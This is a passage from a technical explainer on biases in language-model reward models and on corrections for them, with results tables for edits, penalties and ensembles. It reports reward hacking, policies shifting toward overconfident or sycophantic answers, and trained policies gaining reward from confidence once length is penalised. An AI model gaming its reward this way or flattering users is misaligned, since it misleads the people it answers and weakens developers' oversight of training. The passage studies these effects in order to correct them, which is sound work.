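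A developer can use quality labels to check whether a reward model overrates length by comparing long and short answers that have the same reward score. If the short answers are better, the model overrates length. If they are equally good, a larger share of long answers among the selected answers needs no correction.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but also removed useful information. Overall accuracy fell, and errors more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of a correction, such as a quarter or a half, and measuring true quality at each strength. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one doesn't, the full one is too strong. If no partial correction helps, the attribute being corrected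 probably carried real information.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

One way to correct a reward model is to train it on examples in which the response with the unwanted attribute is the rejected one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To measure the biases, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one attribute, then rewrite the new versions to weaken it again. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps traces of the rewriting from affecting the measurement. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%.

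The researchers made training data from existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the attribute. They added the attribute to the rejected answer and kept the other answer as the preferred one, using 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. After training on all three together, the reward models preferred the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, which closed a little over half of the gap to the human rate. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. The average RewardBench score fell by only about 0.9%.

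The improvement for length is less certain than it appears from these averages. When the researchers trained on length alone, the reward models' preference for the longer version fell by 15.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 29.7. Their disagreement with the human majority on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Two of the corrections went too far. The reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and training against lists raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%. Training against sycophancy raised it from 40.6% to 44.4%. Neither increase is statistically clear, but both fit the rule that an attribute needs no correction if reward models don't favor it more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the corrected reward models for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

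### Editing the last layer

BiasReducer, published in September 2026, is the method behind the edited reward model in the first section. It changes only the weights w of the last layer. Liu and colleagues first trained a small network to read seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, from the internal state. For each attribute, they found the direction C in which the internal state varies with it, and reduced the weights along that direction:

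new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Setting λ = 1 removes the score's linear correlation with the network's reading of the attribute on the original data, and larger values reverse the correlation. The researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, the method chooses up to four edits using only the answers and their scores, without data on which answers people prefer.

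Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The 18.0-point gain is hard to interpret because people preferred the shorter answer in every pair of that benchmark, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

The results for selected answers are stronger evidence. The table compares the original and edited versions of one reward model on identical pools.

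| Policy | N | Needlessly verbose, original | Edited | Words, original | Edited | Quality, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 65% | 55% | 246 | 221 | 4.84 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 64% | 55% | 253 | 220 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 65% | 59% | 265 | 228 | 4.96 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 70% | 57% | 263 | 225 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 72% | 57% | 263 | 218 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
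| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 74% | 62% | 267 | 225 | 4.43 | 4.49 |

The edit lowered verbosity in all six cases without lowering quality. With the edited reward model, verbosity rose by 4 to 5 points between N = 64 and N = 256 for both policies. The rise could be noise, or some bias may remain among the highest scores.

After GRPO training, the share of needlessly verbose answers was lower with the edited reward model than with the original, by 16 points for Qwen (details in the first section) and 15 for Llama. Llama's share was 66% before training, and it fell to 55% with the edited reward model but rose to 70% with the original. The quality of Llama's answers was about the same with both (4.01 and 4.02). Sycophantic answers were also rarer with the edited reward model, at 3% instead of 11% for Llama and 4% instead of 8% for Qwen, but with 100 test prompts these differences are only a few answers.

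All of these downstream tests used one reward model and one AI judge. Liu and colleagues also asked the judge whether answers were more confident than their evidence justified, but published no results for this. Confidence is one of the attributes that may increase when length is rewarded less.

### When one correction strengthens another bias

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for each standard deviation of length and the same for confidence. Suppose also that confident answers tend to be shorter, because they contain fewer caveats, with a correlation of −0.5. If all the quantities are normal, ideal training shifts an attribute's average by β times its covariance with the score. For confidence this is

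β · (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.15β

Removing the length bonus doubles the shift in confidence to 0.30β, because the bonus had been lowering confidence. A test of the edited reward model's length bonus would still show complete success.

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported a training experiment with this pattern. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting.

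| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the starting policy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy starts gaining reward from confidence instead of length.

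The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, so the growing mismatch between them comes mostly from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave the trained policy extra reward for confidence, so the strong penalty may simply have made the policy's answers worse. The result also comes from one policy and one reward model, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

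Sycophancy did not clearly change in this experiment, but it can also vary with length. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had behaved badly, answers that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour answers that endorse bad behaviour.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every output. The same corrected reward model can help one base policy and harm another. The developer therefore has to measure quality and several attributes in the outputs that selection or training produces. For best-of-N, the developer can measure these directly in a labelled pool of outputs from the policy in use. For reinforcement learning, measuring them requires at least a short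 training run. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers reviewed came with enough such evidence.

### Correlations within and across prompts

A reward model's scores can correlate with length simply because some prompts call for long answers and those answers also tend to score high. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so this part of the correlation doesn't affect it. A correction based on the overall correlation can therefore adjust for differences between prompts instead of the effect of length among answers to the same prompt.

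Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models, using pools of 64 answers. The method estimates how reward rises with length over all answers and subtracts that trend. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over the pooled data but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model's within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On school mathematics problems, the method lowered the accuracy of best-of-64 selection with another reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

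Some of the same researchers developed a different method, which finds the length direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on general questions. The newly selected answers had a length-adjusted win rate against the original selections of 51.5% to 54.4% with four of the models, but 46.2% with the fifth.

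Estimating a correction on pooled answers can work. Liu and colleagues estimated their edits that way, and the edits shortened the selected answers. When they instead used differences between two answers to the same prompt, the average gain from a single edit on the style benchmark fell from 15.7 points to at most 1.5. Whatever data a correction comes from, its test has to compare answers within each prompt.

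### Ensembles of reward models

An older remedy combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this reduced reward hacking. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles don't eliminate it, because their members often make the same errors.

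Averaging reward models cancels only the errors that differ between them. Suppose the reward model from the earlier section, whose independent normal errors give it 80% accuracy, also has a length bonus that makes long answers win 55% of mixed pairs. Averaging five such models raises accuracy to about 90%, but long answers now win 56% of mixed pairs because the length bonus stays the same while the random variation in scores shrinks. Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share such a bias, as Kumar and colleagues found for demographic phrases.

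### What the remedies need and cost

| Remedy | Labels needed | Tested on outputs? | Measured or expected cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-amplification penalty | The attribute, for every output in training | Not in its minimal form | Any quality that the attribute carries |
| Fixed length penalty | None, only a token count | GRPO | TriviaQA accuracy from 56% to 41% at the strongest setting |
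| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Preference pairs, plus 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per attribute | No | About 0.9% on RewardBench for three attributes together |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 preference pairs and attribute rewrites, but no preferences for new data | Best-of-N and GRPO | Up to 2 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs; no clear loss in judged quality |
| Ensemble | Preference pairs for several reward models | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning | Mainly extra computation |

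The remedies' drawbacks were measured with different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which remedy is best. For example, the fall in factual accuracy under the length penalty appeared only in the trained policy's answers, so a RewardBench score would not have shown it.

Some attributes are also harder to label than others. A simple program can count words, but recognising sycophancy requires a judge that can identify the user's false beliefs. If nobody can label the attribute reliably, a developer can still cap N or sample from a fixed top fraction of outputs, which limits every bias but also gives up some of the improvement from selection.
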